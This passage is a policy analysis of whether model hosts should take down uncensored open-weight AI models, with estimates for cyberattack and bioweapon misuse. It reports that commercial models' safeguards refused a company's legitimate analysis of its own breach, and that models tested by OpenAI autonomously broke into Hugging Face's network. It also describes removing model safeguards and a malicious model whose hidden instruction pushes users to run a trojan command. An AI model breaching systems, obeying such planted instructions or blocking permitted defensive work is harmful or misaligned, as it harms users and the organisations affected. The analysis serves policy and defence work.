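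### Whether security researchers need these models

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that uncensored models on an open platform are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from distributing such models without restriction on a mass scale. His reasoning applies the friction argument to hacking, where it is strongest for beginners. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies ethics and games technology, also thinks the possible benefits don't justify the risks, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*.

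Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the free program for removing refusals, replies that an uncensored model simply answers questions. He says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, and Woodward agrees that such models help professionals investigate software flaws. Weidmann's claim about demand is hard to check because the many projects that 10a Labs classed as ambiguous may or may not be legitimate.

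Others argue more broadly that open models help defenders. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, says in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* that restricting defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts them at a disadvantage. Z.ai argued that small security teams should have advanced tools, Baptista and Chen reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), he argues that attackers could gain more in some cases, and that testing before release should settle whether a model adds risk.

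The defenders' argument is a good reason to keep the original GLM-5.3 available, but a weaker reason to keep a derivative advertised for attacks. Hugging Face used the original GLM-5.2, not such a derivative, to investigate its own breach. Researchers whose work the official model refuses do have a use for an uncensored version, but they can make one or use one that isn't advertised for attacks. The October removal therefore did limited harm to researchers, and it caused attackers limited inconvenience because they had the same alternatives.

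Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research was the basis for abliteration, wants a compromise in which people can adapt models without removing almost every restriction. Nobody has shown that such a model would satisfy security researchers and still be much less useful to criminals.

### Estimates for the four questions

The estimates below are for a GLM-5.3 derivative that its uploader advertises for cyberattacks. They are judgements informed by the evidence above, and a platform with good records could narrow them.

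**Number of misusers.** ThreatDown counted 22 million downloads in 30 days for more than 6,000 models labelled as having no safeguards, an average of roughly 3,700 each. A few popular models account for most downloads, so 100 to 4,000 a month is a reasonable range for one derivative. If 5 to 25 per cent of those downloads are each by a different person planning attacks, the derivative has 5 to 1,000 misusers a month. The 25 per cent figure is the share of projects that 10a Labs classed as explicitly malicious, which is only a rough guide to the share of people. Derivatives of the full GLM-5.3 are probably near the bottom of the range because the model needs so much hardware.

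Beginners probably still cause a minority of the damage from cyberattacks, because organised criminals choose richer victims and know how to collect the money. A range of 5 to 30 per cent for the beginners' share allows for the possibility that recent models have already made beginners more dangerous.

If only one of several equivalent models disappeared, almost nobody would give up. If the main platforms kept removing every uncensored version of GLM-5.3, perhaps 5 to 25 per cent of beginners would give up. This is below the 10 to 40 per cent suggested earlier for sustained removal because the original model would still be available and could do much of the same work.

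The damage from one successful attack depends more on the victim than on the model. A beginner who breaks into a home computer may cause a small loss, while a skilled team that disables a hospital or a pipeline can cost the public hundreds of millions of dollars.

| Question | Beginners | Criminals who buy services | Skilled teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people would misuse it through this source? | 5–1,000 a month | None directly, but one seller could serve 10–1,000 | 0–20 a month |
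| How much of the harm do they cause? | 5–30% | 20–50% | 40–70% |
| How many give up if one listing goes? | 0–2% | About 0% | About 0% |
| How many give up if the main platforms keep removing every uncensored version? | 5–25% | About 0% while a seller has a copy | 0–1% |
| How much harm does one success do? | Usually under $10,000, occasionally millions | $1,000 to $1 million | $100,000 to hundreds of millions |

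If we count only the effect on beginners, removing one listing prevents at most 0.6 per cent of the harm done with models modified for cyberattacks. Sustained removal prevents about 0.3 to 7.5 per cent, and less if many beginners already have a copy. The beginners' share of the harm is the estimate most likely to change as models improve. If it rose to 60 per cent, sustained removal could prevent up to 15 per cent of the harm, as long as the beginners who lost access didn't pay a seller instead.

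## Judging removal when the fear is a mass-casualty attack

The reply to the friction argument is that a takedown can't reduce the risk of catastrophe, because only capable actors could cause one and they will easily find an equally good mirror. Biological weapons are a good test of this, because one successful attack could kill a very large number of people and lack of skill is a large part of why such attacks are rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that people who want to commit such an attack seldom have the expertise and resources they would need. It also cites Dario Amodei's worry that AI could supply the missing expertise to malicious people of average ability.

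### Whether only experts could cause a catastrophe

AI developers distinguish between helping novices with known weapons and helping experts with new ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. A higher level, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic has two similar thresholds. CB-1 concerns giving people with basic technical training help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns giving more expert teams help with novel ones.

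An expert team capable of designing a new weapon can almost certainly find a copy of a model that has been taken down, so if removal reduces catastrophic risk at all, it will mostly be by hindering people who need the kind of help described by "High" and CB-1. These people may have some training. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, which could include a recent biology graduate.

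A developer's decision to treat a model as having reached one of these levels doesn't prove that novices can now build weapons. Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help. But that uncertainty also means these companies can't be confident that only experts pose a threat.

The main reason to think unskilled people will keep failing is that an attack requires many steps to succeed in sequence, and AI helps substantially with few of them (Olvera, *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*). If there are seven steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of working, the whole plan works less than 1 per cent of the time.

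By the same arithmetic, AI's effect depends on how many steps it helps with. If AI raised the chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent at just one step, the plan would be a fifth more likely to work. If it did so at all seven, the plan's chance of success would rise from 0.8 to 2.8 per cent. Any one attacker would still very probably fail, but success would be about 3.6 times as likely.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, think biosecurity experts rely too much on attackers' inexperience. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn through practice and can't easily get from text. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If so, at least some attacks require fewer or easier steps than the seven Olvera assumes.

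### What a laboratory trial found

AI models do very well on written biology tests, and they help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

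*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned half to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Participants had eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory to work alone on five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used isn't known to cause disease.

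The models were closed ones from mid-2025. Their safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen for dangerous requests, were turned off, so the models were somewhat like an open-weight model without safeguards.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

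Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks, which they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI made a person 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit but are also consistent with no benefit.

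The trial does make a very large effect from those models unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The mid-2025 models probably provided well under a fivefold uplift on tasks like these.

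Some of the results support Jia and colleagues, and others support Olvera. More than half of the people without AI grew cells successfully, a skill the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, even though they were given a laboratory and materials. A real attacker would have to obtain both and then combine the steps, neither of which the trial required.

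The trial is much weaker evidence about current models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined participants' conversations with the AI and found that it frequently gave them incorrect advice. Their summary graphic shows the accuracy of advice rising between mid-2025 and 2026. Newer models may help more if bad advice was a major reason for the failures, but better advice may change little if most failures came from clumsy technique. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the techniques done.

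No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices using 2026 models. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience, but it was small. Developers had released better models by the time Hong and colleagues published their results. Open-weight models have recently been only months behind closed ones, so the best open models of late 2026 are probably better than the closed models in Hong and colleagues' trial.

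### People between novice and expert

Hong and colleagues studied novices, but people with some training may gain more from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that someone with university-level biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. An expert in a neighbouring field can use AI to fill gaps in knowledge. Specialists mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting.

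Legitimate research offers some evidence for this. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, an AI system that helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments, but they don't show how well the researchers would have done without it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, prior biology experience made no significant difference to how much AI helped people grow cells. That is only weak evidence against the idea, since everyone in the trial was close to a beginner.

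The middle group could grow quickly as models improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30,000 people could carry out a biological attack without AI, 300,000 could with today's models, and 3 million could with better ones. If one in a million of these people wanted to, the expected number both willing and able would rise from 0.03 to 0.3 and then to 3. Of the 3 million, 99 per cent would need a model's help.

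AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks by themselves, could speed up this growth. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that agents can increasingly run specialist biological design software, so more people could use it for harm. Agents also increase the danger from experts by letting them test many more designs.

If enough people come to depend on a model, casual and less capable users will account for part of the catastrophic risk, and *c* (their share of the harm) will no longer be zero. The friction argument could then apply to catastrophe. But someone who needs help with biology can still be good at finding files. A takedown can stop only someone who needs the model, has no copy, and can't find another copy or a good substitute.

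The lone microbiologist described earlier, who had little money or experience with AI, could meet those conditions. A group is less likely to meet them. Chan and colleagues note that organised groups can pool their skills, so a group of six needs only one member who can find and run a model. They also warn about insiders, who can get round checks at their own institutions. An insider may already have the materials and training that other people lack, and want a model only for a few specific questions.

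### Finding a copy and being able to use it

Capable actors can probably find a mirror of any popular model easily. But someone who has the file may still be unable to run it, or may be able to run it but not adapt it.

The most capable open-weight models are too large to run on an ordinary computer. Tse and colleagues write that serving and retraining the largest ones takes substantial computing power and technical expertise, and that this concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. Their framework gives no figures for this. Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, helped produce the framework and has an interest in the conclusion that few people can misuse its largest models.

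Renting makes the hardware less of an obstacle. Someone with a few thousand dollars could probably rent enough machines to run even a very large model for some time. The remaining obstacle is knowing how to set the model up, and a competent programmer could do that or ask another model for instructions.

Adapting a model takes more skill, but one person can do it for many others by publishing the result. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team found it trivial and cheap to remove safeguards from open-weight models. She thinks "many capable actors" could do this.

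Some specialist biological models need less hardware than the largest language models. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open source. Taking down a general language model leaves these tools available, although a person with little training may need the language model to use them.

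The claim about mirrors therefore holds almost completely for states and well-funded groups. It is weaker for an isolated person who understands biology but has never rented a server, because that person could have the right file and still be unable to use it.

### Whether ending hosted access matters more

People who can't run a large model themselves can pay to use one that a company runs. In September 2026, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) compared several models on a question about preparing samples for diagnosing infections. It used OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models through one account. DeepSeek's model took about three and a half minutes and cost five cents, and an expert molecular biologist gave its answer 85 per cent. The whole comparison, including closed models, cost $4.59.

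This was one harmless question with one judge, so it is weak evidence about dangerous work. But hosted access removed the need for hardware, and the user didn't have to find a file, rent a machine or install anything.

For the largest models, ending hosted access would probably hinder people with some biology training more than deleting the files would. They could keep using a hosted version if only the files were deleted, but without hosts they would have to set up the model themselves, which skilled teams could do anyway.

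However, this works only if nearly every host withdraws the model, since users can easily switch hosts. Hosts also often serve the official version of a model, which may refuse some dangerous requests. Deleting an uncensored derivative that no company hosts would not affect people who use hosted models.

Security is also a reason to keep some hosted access. A host can see requests and could report someone who appears to be planning an attack, whereas nobody can monitor a copy on a private machine. Withdrawal could make an attack harder to prevent if it pushes a dangerous person from a monitored host to a private copy. This argument is weak for a host that keeps no records and screens nothing.

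The test proposed earlier, in which biologists look for a deleted harmless model, could measure the difference. One group would lose only the public download pages, another only the hosts, and a third both. Researchers would time how long people in each group took to get useful answers from that model or an equally good one. The test would cost much less than an eight-week laboratory trial, but it would measure access to a model and not the ability to build anything.

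### Removing a model before copies spread

A very early takedown may keep a model from everyone who doesn't already have it, if nobody who would share it has downloaded it. Once somebody has posted a public copy, removal mostly makes people spend longer looking for the model.

The chance of stopping the spread falls quickly as downloads increase. If each person who has downloaded a model has the same independent chance *p* of publishing a copy, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is:

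chance of a public copy = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose one downloader in 1,000 would publish a copy. After 50 downloads, the chance of a public copy is about 5 per cent. After 1,000 downloads it is 63 per cent, and after 5,000 it is more than 99 per cent. The real proportion of downloaders who would publish a copy is unknown, and announcing the takedown would probably raise it by giving people a reason to save and share the model.

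For a major release, these numbers leave almost no time to act. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month, or about 70 a minute, so it would pass 1,000 downloads in about 15 minutes. Reaching 1,000 different people would take somewhat longer because some people download a model more than once, but no platform could assess a biological risk that quickly.

An obscure derivative model might take months to reach 1,000 downloads, so a platform that noticed a new one trained on dangerous biological material could have a real chance of removing it before copies spread. This is probably the strongest case for a takedown aimed at catastrophic risk, because the specialist training would be hard to replace and few people would have the file.

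For a popular general model, the equivalent moment comes before the weights are published. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai first gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights last. Until it published them, Z.ai could still have withdrawn the model from everyone. If a model proves unacceptably dangerous after its release, Tse and colleagues recommend measures across the wider ecosystem.

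### What a few months' delay is worth

A late takedown of a popular model can at best delay some people, and the delay ends when they find a copy or an equally useful model. Open-weight models improve quickly. They trail closed models by about four months in cyber capability, and if the gap is similar in other areas, another open model could soon match the one that was removed.

Sometimes a substitute for a removed model is already available. In bede.im's comparison, models from Kimi and DeepSeek tied for first place, so a person who lost one could have used the other. But Kimi K3 was no substitute for GLM-5.3 on the hardest cyberattack tasks. A platform should compare models on the specific ability it is worried about, because overall rankings could miss such a gap.

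Someone who can no longer get an open model might also get much of the same help from a closed one. In Zhang's study of computer-based tasks, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards. However, the developer of a closed model could notice this use and close the account.

A short delay may achieve little. Suppose a model adds risk at a steady rate until a comparable one appears four months later. A takedown that stopped everyone would prevent only four months of that added risk. If it delayed a fifth of the relevant people for the whole period, it would prevent the equivalent of about 24 days.

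Whether those 24 days matter depends on what happens during the delay. Some people will lose interest or ask for help in places where the police notice them. Governments and companies could also use the time to improve defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. But a patient attacker may wait. Some of the American terrorism plots described earlier took more than three years to plan, and a gap of four months might not change the outcome of such a plot.

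The delay lasts longer if platforms and hosts also remove each comparable model that follows, but that would be a much larger policy than a single takedown and would need cooperation from companies in several countries. A later model might also be less useful to an attacker if its developer had filtered dangerous material out of the training data.

### Estimates for the four questions

The ranges below are for a leading open-weight language model with its safeguards disabled. They assume that the original model is taken down too and that no comparable model is available. They are judgements with much weaker support than the estimates for deepfakes, because almost nobody has carried out this kind of attack.

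**Number of misusers.** Successful biological attacks are extremely rare, but some plans fail or end before anyone notices them. To allow for these, we can estimate that 0 to 15 people or groups a year would make a serious attempt with a particular model. Most would probably be novices, who are the least likely to succeed.

**Skill and persistence.** People with some relevant training may account for 20 to 60 per cent of the risk the model adds. Specialists, well-funded groups and states are more likely to succeed, but many of them could do much of the work without the model. Nearly everyone making a serious attempt would be more persistent than a casual user, so fewer would give up than in the earlier estimates for large models.

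If one platform removes the model after copies have spread, almost everyone can use another source. If all the main platforms and hosts remove it at that stage, perhaps 2 to 20 per cent of people with some training would give up or lose several months. If they all remove it before copies spread, the figure could be 10 to 50 per cent, because people would have to use a weaker model.

A single successful attack could kill anywhere from a few people to millions. The table gives the range for each group, and the upper ends are much less likely than the lower ones.

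| Question | Lone novices | People with some relevant training | Specialists, well-funded groups and states |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many would misuse the model through this source? | 0–10 a year | 0–3 a year | 0–2 a year |
| How much of the model's added risk do they account for? | 0–15% | 20–60% | 30–80% |
| How many give up or lose months if one platform acts late? | 0–2% | 0–1% | About 0% |
| How many if all the main platforms and hosts act late? | 5–30% | 2–20% | 0–1% |
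| How many if they all act before copies spread? | 20–60% | 10–50% | 0–20% |
| How much harm would one success do? | A few to thousands of deaths | Dozens to millions of deaths | Thousands to millions of deaths |

Combining the shares of risk with the shares of people affected gives the percentage of the model's added risk that each response prevents. Late removal by one platform prevents less than 1 per cent, late action by all the main platforms and hosts about 0.4 to 16 per cent, and action before copies spread about 2 to 43 per cent. These reductions last only until a comparable model appears. If one is already available and easy to use, all three figures are close to zero.

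## Counting the costs and comparing milder measures

Taking down a popular general-purpose model can inconvenience millions of honest users, while taking down a derivative built for abuse affects far fewer because it has few honest uses. In both cases, the inconvenience to honest users and the delay to misusers depend on how easily people can find another copy. If a mirror comes up in the first search, both groups lose a few minutes.

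Honest users may still lose more from a takedown than people who misuse the model, because honest users tend to be more careful about where a file comes from. A hospital may forbid its staff to install a model from an unknown account, while a teenager who wants to make deepfakes will probably try it.

### What lawful users lose

Open weights let outsiders examine and change a model's internal workings, which they can't do through a chat window. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the leading ones. Nobody appears to have measured how much research earlier takedowns have prevented, so decision-makers will have to describe this loss in words rather than numbers.

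A takedown can also break products that download their model automatically from a particular page. New installations fail, though existing ones keep working. Qazinform reports that the publication Popular AI advised developers in September 2026 to keep their own copies of important models for this kind of reason.

Published research may depend on one exact set of weights. If the original page is gone, other researchers can use a mirror, but they can confirm that it has the same weights only if somebody recorded the original file's digital fingerprint. A compressed copy is not an adequate substitute because it can give different answers.

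Takedowns also make research about harmful models harder to check. For example, a large account disappeared after 10a Labs counted its models, so nobody can now open its pages to see whether GPT-5 sorted those models correctly. A platform can avoid this loss by keeping removed models in storage and giving vetted researchers access.

The loss from taking down a derivative model depends on how narrow its purpose is. An add-on model that makes sexual images of one actress has almost no lawful use, while a general uncensored model has several. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at an American counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that police might use an uncensored model to simulate terrorist attacks. If uncensored models were taken down, police forces could make their own or arrange private access to one, but a novelist with no technical skill might go without.

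### Mistakes and staff time

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms that made them, and the platforms reversed 30 per cent of those decisions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, independent bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the disputes they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

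The error rate for all decisions is probably much lower, since people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case. These figures also cover platforms in general, and model hosts may do better or worse. The figures are still a good reason to offer an appeal. Hugging Face's content policy, as ConductAtlas quotes it, commits the company to taking part in good faith if a user goes to an independent body.

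Automated removal would make many more mistakes. Lin and colleagues' best method labelled 99 per cent of their test models correctly, but Hugging Face hosts more than three million models. If the method wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the ordinary ones, that would be about 30,000 models, more than twice the roughly 12,000 uncensored repositories that 10a Labs counted. A person should review each flagged model before the platform removes it.

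People upload about 11 uncensored original models a day, so reviewing each for half an hour would take about five and a half hours daily. Compressed copies, false alarms and appeals would add to that, but Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy for $12.93 billion, can afford several reviewers.

Hugging Face also relies on reports from users, but reporting a repository opens a public discussion, according to its *Moderation* page. A woman who uses the standard report button to report a model trained to make sexual images of her would therefore draw attention to the model. A private form would be cheap and avoid this.

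Inconsistent removals also make a platform's other decisions harder to defend. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* appeared weeks after Hugging Face confirmed that China had blocked its site. Even if the company had a good reason for treating the two presidents differently, users could reasonably suspect political pressure.

### What the Hugging Face breach showed about defenders

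In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's network. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and moved into several internal systems. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that its models had carried out the attack during an evaluation.

Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 events to analyse. It first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the record contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside its network.

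This is good evidence that defenders benefit from having a capable open-weight model. A security team that had to look for a mirror during an attack would lose time and might not trust what it found, whereas an attacker who is still planning can usually wait. Removing GLM-5.2 could therefore hurt an unprepared defender more than a patient attacker. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a model tested and ready before an incident, and those that do would already have a copy.

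The breach is much weaker evidence for keeping uncensored derivatives available, since the official GLM-5.2 was good enough.

The breach also doesn't show that closed models can't help defenders. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Anthropic is adjusting how often its safeguards block legitimate requests. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the provider had no way to check who was asking, and that it could have made a narrow exception if it had been able to confirm that the records came from Hugging Face's own systems. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops technology for this kind of checking, so it has an interest in the argument, but its diagnosis fits what happened.

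Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew a broader conclusion in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, telling Forlini (2026) that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the capabilities attackers have. But his business depends on such models. GLM-5.2 also has about 753 billion parameters, which makes it too large for many defenders to run easily. It scored significantly lower than Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6 on a CAISI software-engineering test, so a defender whose provider allowed the work might do better with a closed model.

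### How a takedown can backfire

People who expect a takedown may download a model while they still can. In November 2026, the blogger Da7em urged readers to save models in case Hugging Face closed, and suggested keeping compressed versions and even models their computers couldn't yet run. Delangue replied, "We're not going anywhere!" There are no figures for how many people stockpiled models.

Even moderate stockpiling could cancel much of a takedown's benefit. In the earlier example, 400 of 1,000 casual users did not yet have the model, and the takedown stopped 30 per cent of those 400, or 120 people. If news of the plan led 200 of them to download it first, the takedown would stop only 60. A platform can reduce stockpiling by disabling downloads immediately and hearing the uploader's appeal afterwards, although honest users then get no warning.

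Civitai's experience suggests that most models don't reappear on a major platform even when users have some notice. 404 Media reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after changing its policy, so the 5,000 or more that users moved to Hugging Face were at most about a tenth. That share doesn't include private copies or models on the separate archive site.

Users who move may also end up on a site with weaker moderation. A site that exists to preserve deleted models is less likely than Hugging Face to respond when a victim asks it to remove a model.

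Researchers then see less of what is happening. 10a Labs could count uncensored models because Hugging Face lists them publicly, but models on private machines are much harder to study. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026) describes a 293-day study of models run through Ollama on computers reachable from the internet. The researchers could read the system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave, for only about a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5 per cent of those could enable harmful activity, but had no such evidence about the rest. The study didn't include computers that weren't reachable from the internet.

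Good records can limit this loss. Two University of Zurich researchers gave 404 Media a list of deleted Civitai models, which helped it find the ones that had been re-uploaded. Before a large removal, a platform could privately give researchers a similar list.

A takedown may also falsely reassure people. Someone who read only that Hugging Face had removed a GLM-5.3 derivative advertised for cyberattacks might have thought such models were gone from the site, when equivalent ones were still there. The platform's managers could make the same mistake and stop checking for re-uploads. Reporting how many known copies remain, without linking to them, would make this mistake less likely.

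### Whether malware counts as useful friction

The five malicious repositories that Malspark found in November 2026 had 2,428 downloads in total, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). The security researcher Düzgün examined 3.27 million public Hugging Face repositories to find them. 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, gives a later count of 2,807 downloads by 29 November.

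Two of the repositories imitated popular uncensored models. Their uploader had attached a Windows trojan to the end of the model file, a part that programs running the model don't read. A hidden instruction made the model start every answer with a command. Chatting with the model was harmless in itself, but a user who ran the command installed the trojan, which could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures through the webcam. The other three repositories held coding models and targeted AI agents.

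The number of infections was probably far lower than the number of downloads. According to 黃, the uploader of the two uncensored models first offered clean files to attract users, and set the trap only on 26 November, a day before the count of 2,428. Many people would have downloaded a harmless version, and others would have ignored the command.

An estimate of how many users give up after a takedown can include people who stop looking for a copy because they fear malware. But that fear is a bad reason for a takedown, because malware harms people whatever they meant to do with the model. Someone who steals a hobbyist's passwords may also get into an employer's network and harm people who never downloaded anything.

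Malware also appears outside uncensored models. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a malicious imitation of an OpenAI tool for finding personal information in text. It reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and recorded about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated the number. Investigators found six more repositories with similar malware, only one of which had "uncensored" in its name.

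Legal penalties can also frighten people away from a model, but a court can hear a defence and match the penalty to what the person did. A platform should remove malware as fast as it can, and count any infections that a takedown causes as part of the takedown's harm.

### Alternatives to removal

Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, from 2023, lists milder options it considers when users flag a model as high-risk. The company can make the model less visible in feeds and the trending list, ask the owner to restrict access or make the model private, or disable access itself. The table compares removal with five alternatives.

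| Measure | Who it mainly slows | What lawful users lose | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from one platform | People who don't know of another copy | The usual source, and sometimes the ability to repeat earlier work | Yes, but not the copies people made in response |
| Hiding a model from search | People browsing without a particular model in mind | The chance to discover it | Yes, at once |
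| Requiring identification | Casual users who fear getting caught | Anonymity and some time | Yes, except for leaks of personal data |
| Ending hosted use | People who can't install or run a model | Free demonstrations and access without hardware | Yes, at once |
| Acting on large redistributors | People who need compressed, ready-made copies | Versions that run on cheap computers | Mostly, unless the redistributor leaves |
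| Filtering training data before the next release | Everyone who wants the missing knowledge, including skilled users | Help with legitimate work in the same field | Only by further training |

Hiding a model leaves its page in place, so links to it in published papers and programs still work. Links shared on forums also still work, so hiding has almost no effect on people who get one there. Hiding is therefore more useful for undressing tools that people find while browsing than for a well-known hacking model. Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" tag is weaker still, because it puts a warning in front of the page that visitors can dismiss with one click or turn off permanently.

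Requiring identification could deter people who could easily find the file. A student who wants to make fake nude images of a classmate may not want the download recorded under his name. This works only if the platform verifies identities, and users only had to accept conditions to download an uncensored GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face. Anyone who passes the check can still publish a copy. The records would also be a target for thieves, and Hugging Face's breach is a reason to collect as few as possible.

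Ending hosted use affects the least skilled users most. It would have cut off everyone who sent requests to image-editing Spaces like Bouchaud and Semenzin's decoys, while leaving the model files up for researchers. Screening requests would restrict lawful users less. Hugging Face has reportedly claimed that it can't technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform, and the Joint Economic Committee asked in a letter what the specific obstacles were. Even if the claim is true, the company could require filters on the most popular image-editing Spaces and switch off any whose owners refuse.

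Acting on large redistributors can reach many users with few decisions, because a handful of accounts publish most of the compressed copies. Kamachee and colleagues similarly find that a disproportionate share of sexual AI videos come from a few models, including the Wan 2.x family, whose variants spread mainly through a few platforms such as Civitai. A platform should first ask a redistributor to remove particular models, because closing a large account could take down thousands of harmless models.

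Filtering training data is the only one of these measures that could seriously hinder a skilled user, who would have to train the model on the missing material. It is most promising for biological weapons. Casper and colleagues review experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. One method used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents. But another attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective, and filtering seems to work worse for niche scientific topics and for simple tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. Knowledge of cyberattacks may also be hard to filter out without removing what defenders need.

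Filtering training data doesn't affect models that are already public. When Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, many users kept using the older version. Filtering too much is easier to correct than filtering too little, because a developer can restore the material in a later release but can't take back weights it has already published.

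## Weighing benefit against cost

To decide whether a takedown is worth what honest users lose, a platform needs an estimate of the harm it prevents. For each group of users, the expected benefit is:

*B* = *N* × *d* × (1 − *s*) × *q* × *h*

- *N* is the number of people who would misuse the model through this source.
- *d* is the share of them who fail to get the model after its removal.
- *s* is the share of those people who do equal harm with a substitute.
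- *q* is the chance that a person who has the model succeeds in causing the harm.
- *h* is the harm that one success does.

The product of the first three terms is the number of people the takedown stops, and multiplying that by *q* and *h* gives the harm it prevents. *N* should exclude people who already have a copy. The earlier estimates of how many people "give up" already account for substitutes, so they should replace the whole of *d* × (1 − *s*).

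Someone who does half as much harm with a weaker model counts as half a person in *s*. If blocked users move to something worse, such as an unmoderated undressing site, *s* can exceed one, in which case the takedown does more harm than good.

### Three invented cases

Comparing different harms requires a common unit. In these cases, one unit is the harm to one person depicted in a sexual deepfake, and a catastrophe counts as 1,000,000 units, such as 10,000 deaths at 100 units each. Counting a death as 100 units is a value judgement, and counting it as 1,000 would make the benefit in the second and third cases ten times as large.

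| Group | Calculation | Benefit | Cut in the group's harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many casual abusers | 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 | 750 | 15% |
| Five capable actors | 5 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 0.5% |
| A thousand novices | 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.00001 × 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 15% |

In the first case, 10,000 people want to make a deepfake of somebody. The takedown leaves 3,000 of them without the model, and half of those use another tool, so 1,500 give up. Half of the 1,500 would have succeeded, so the takedown spares 750 of 5,000 victims.

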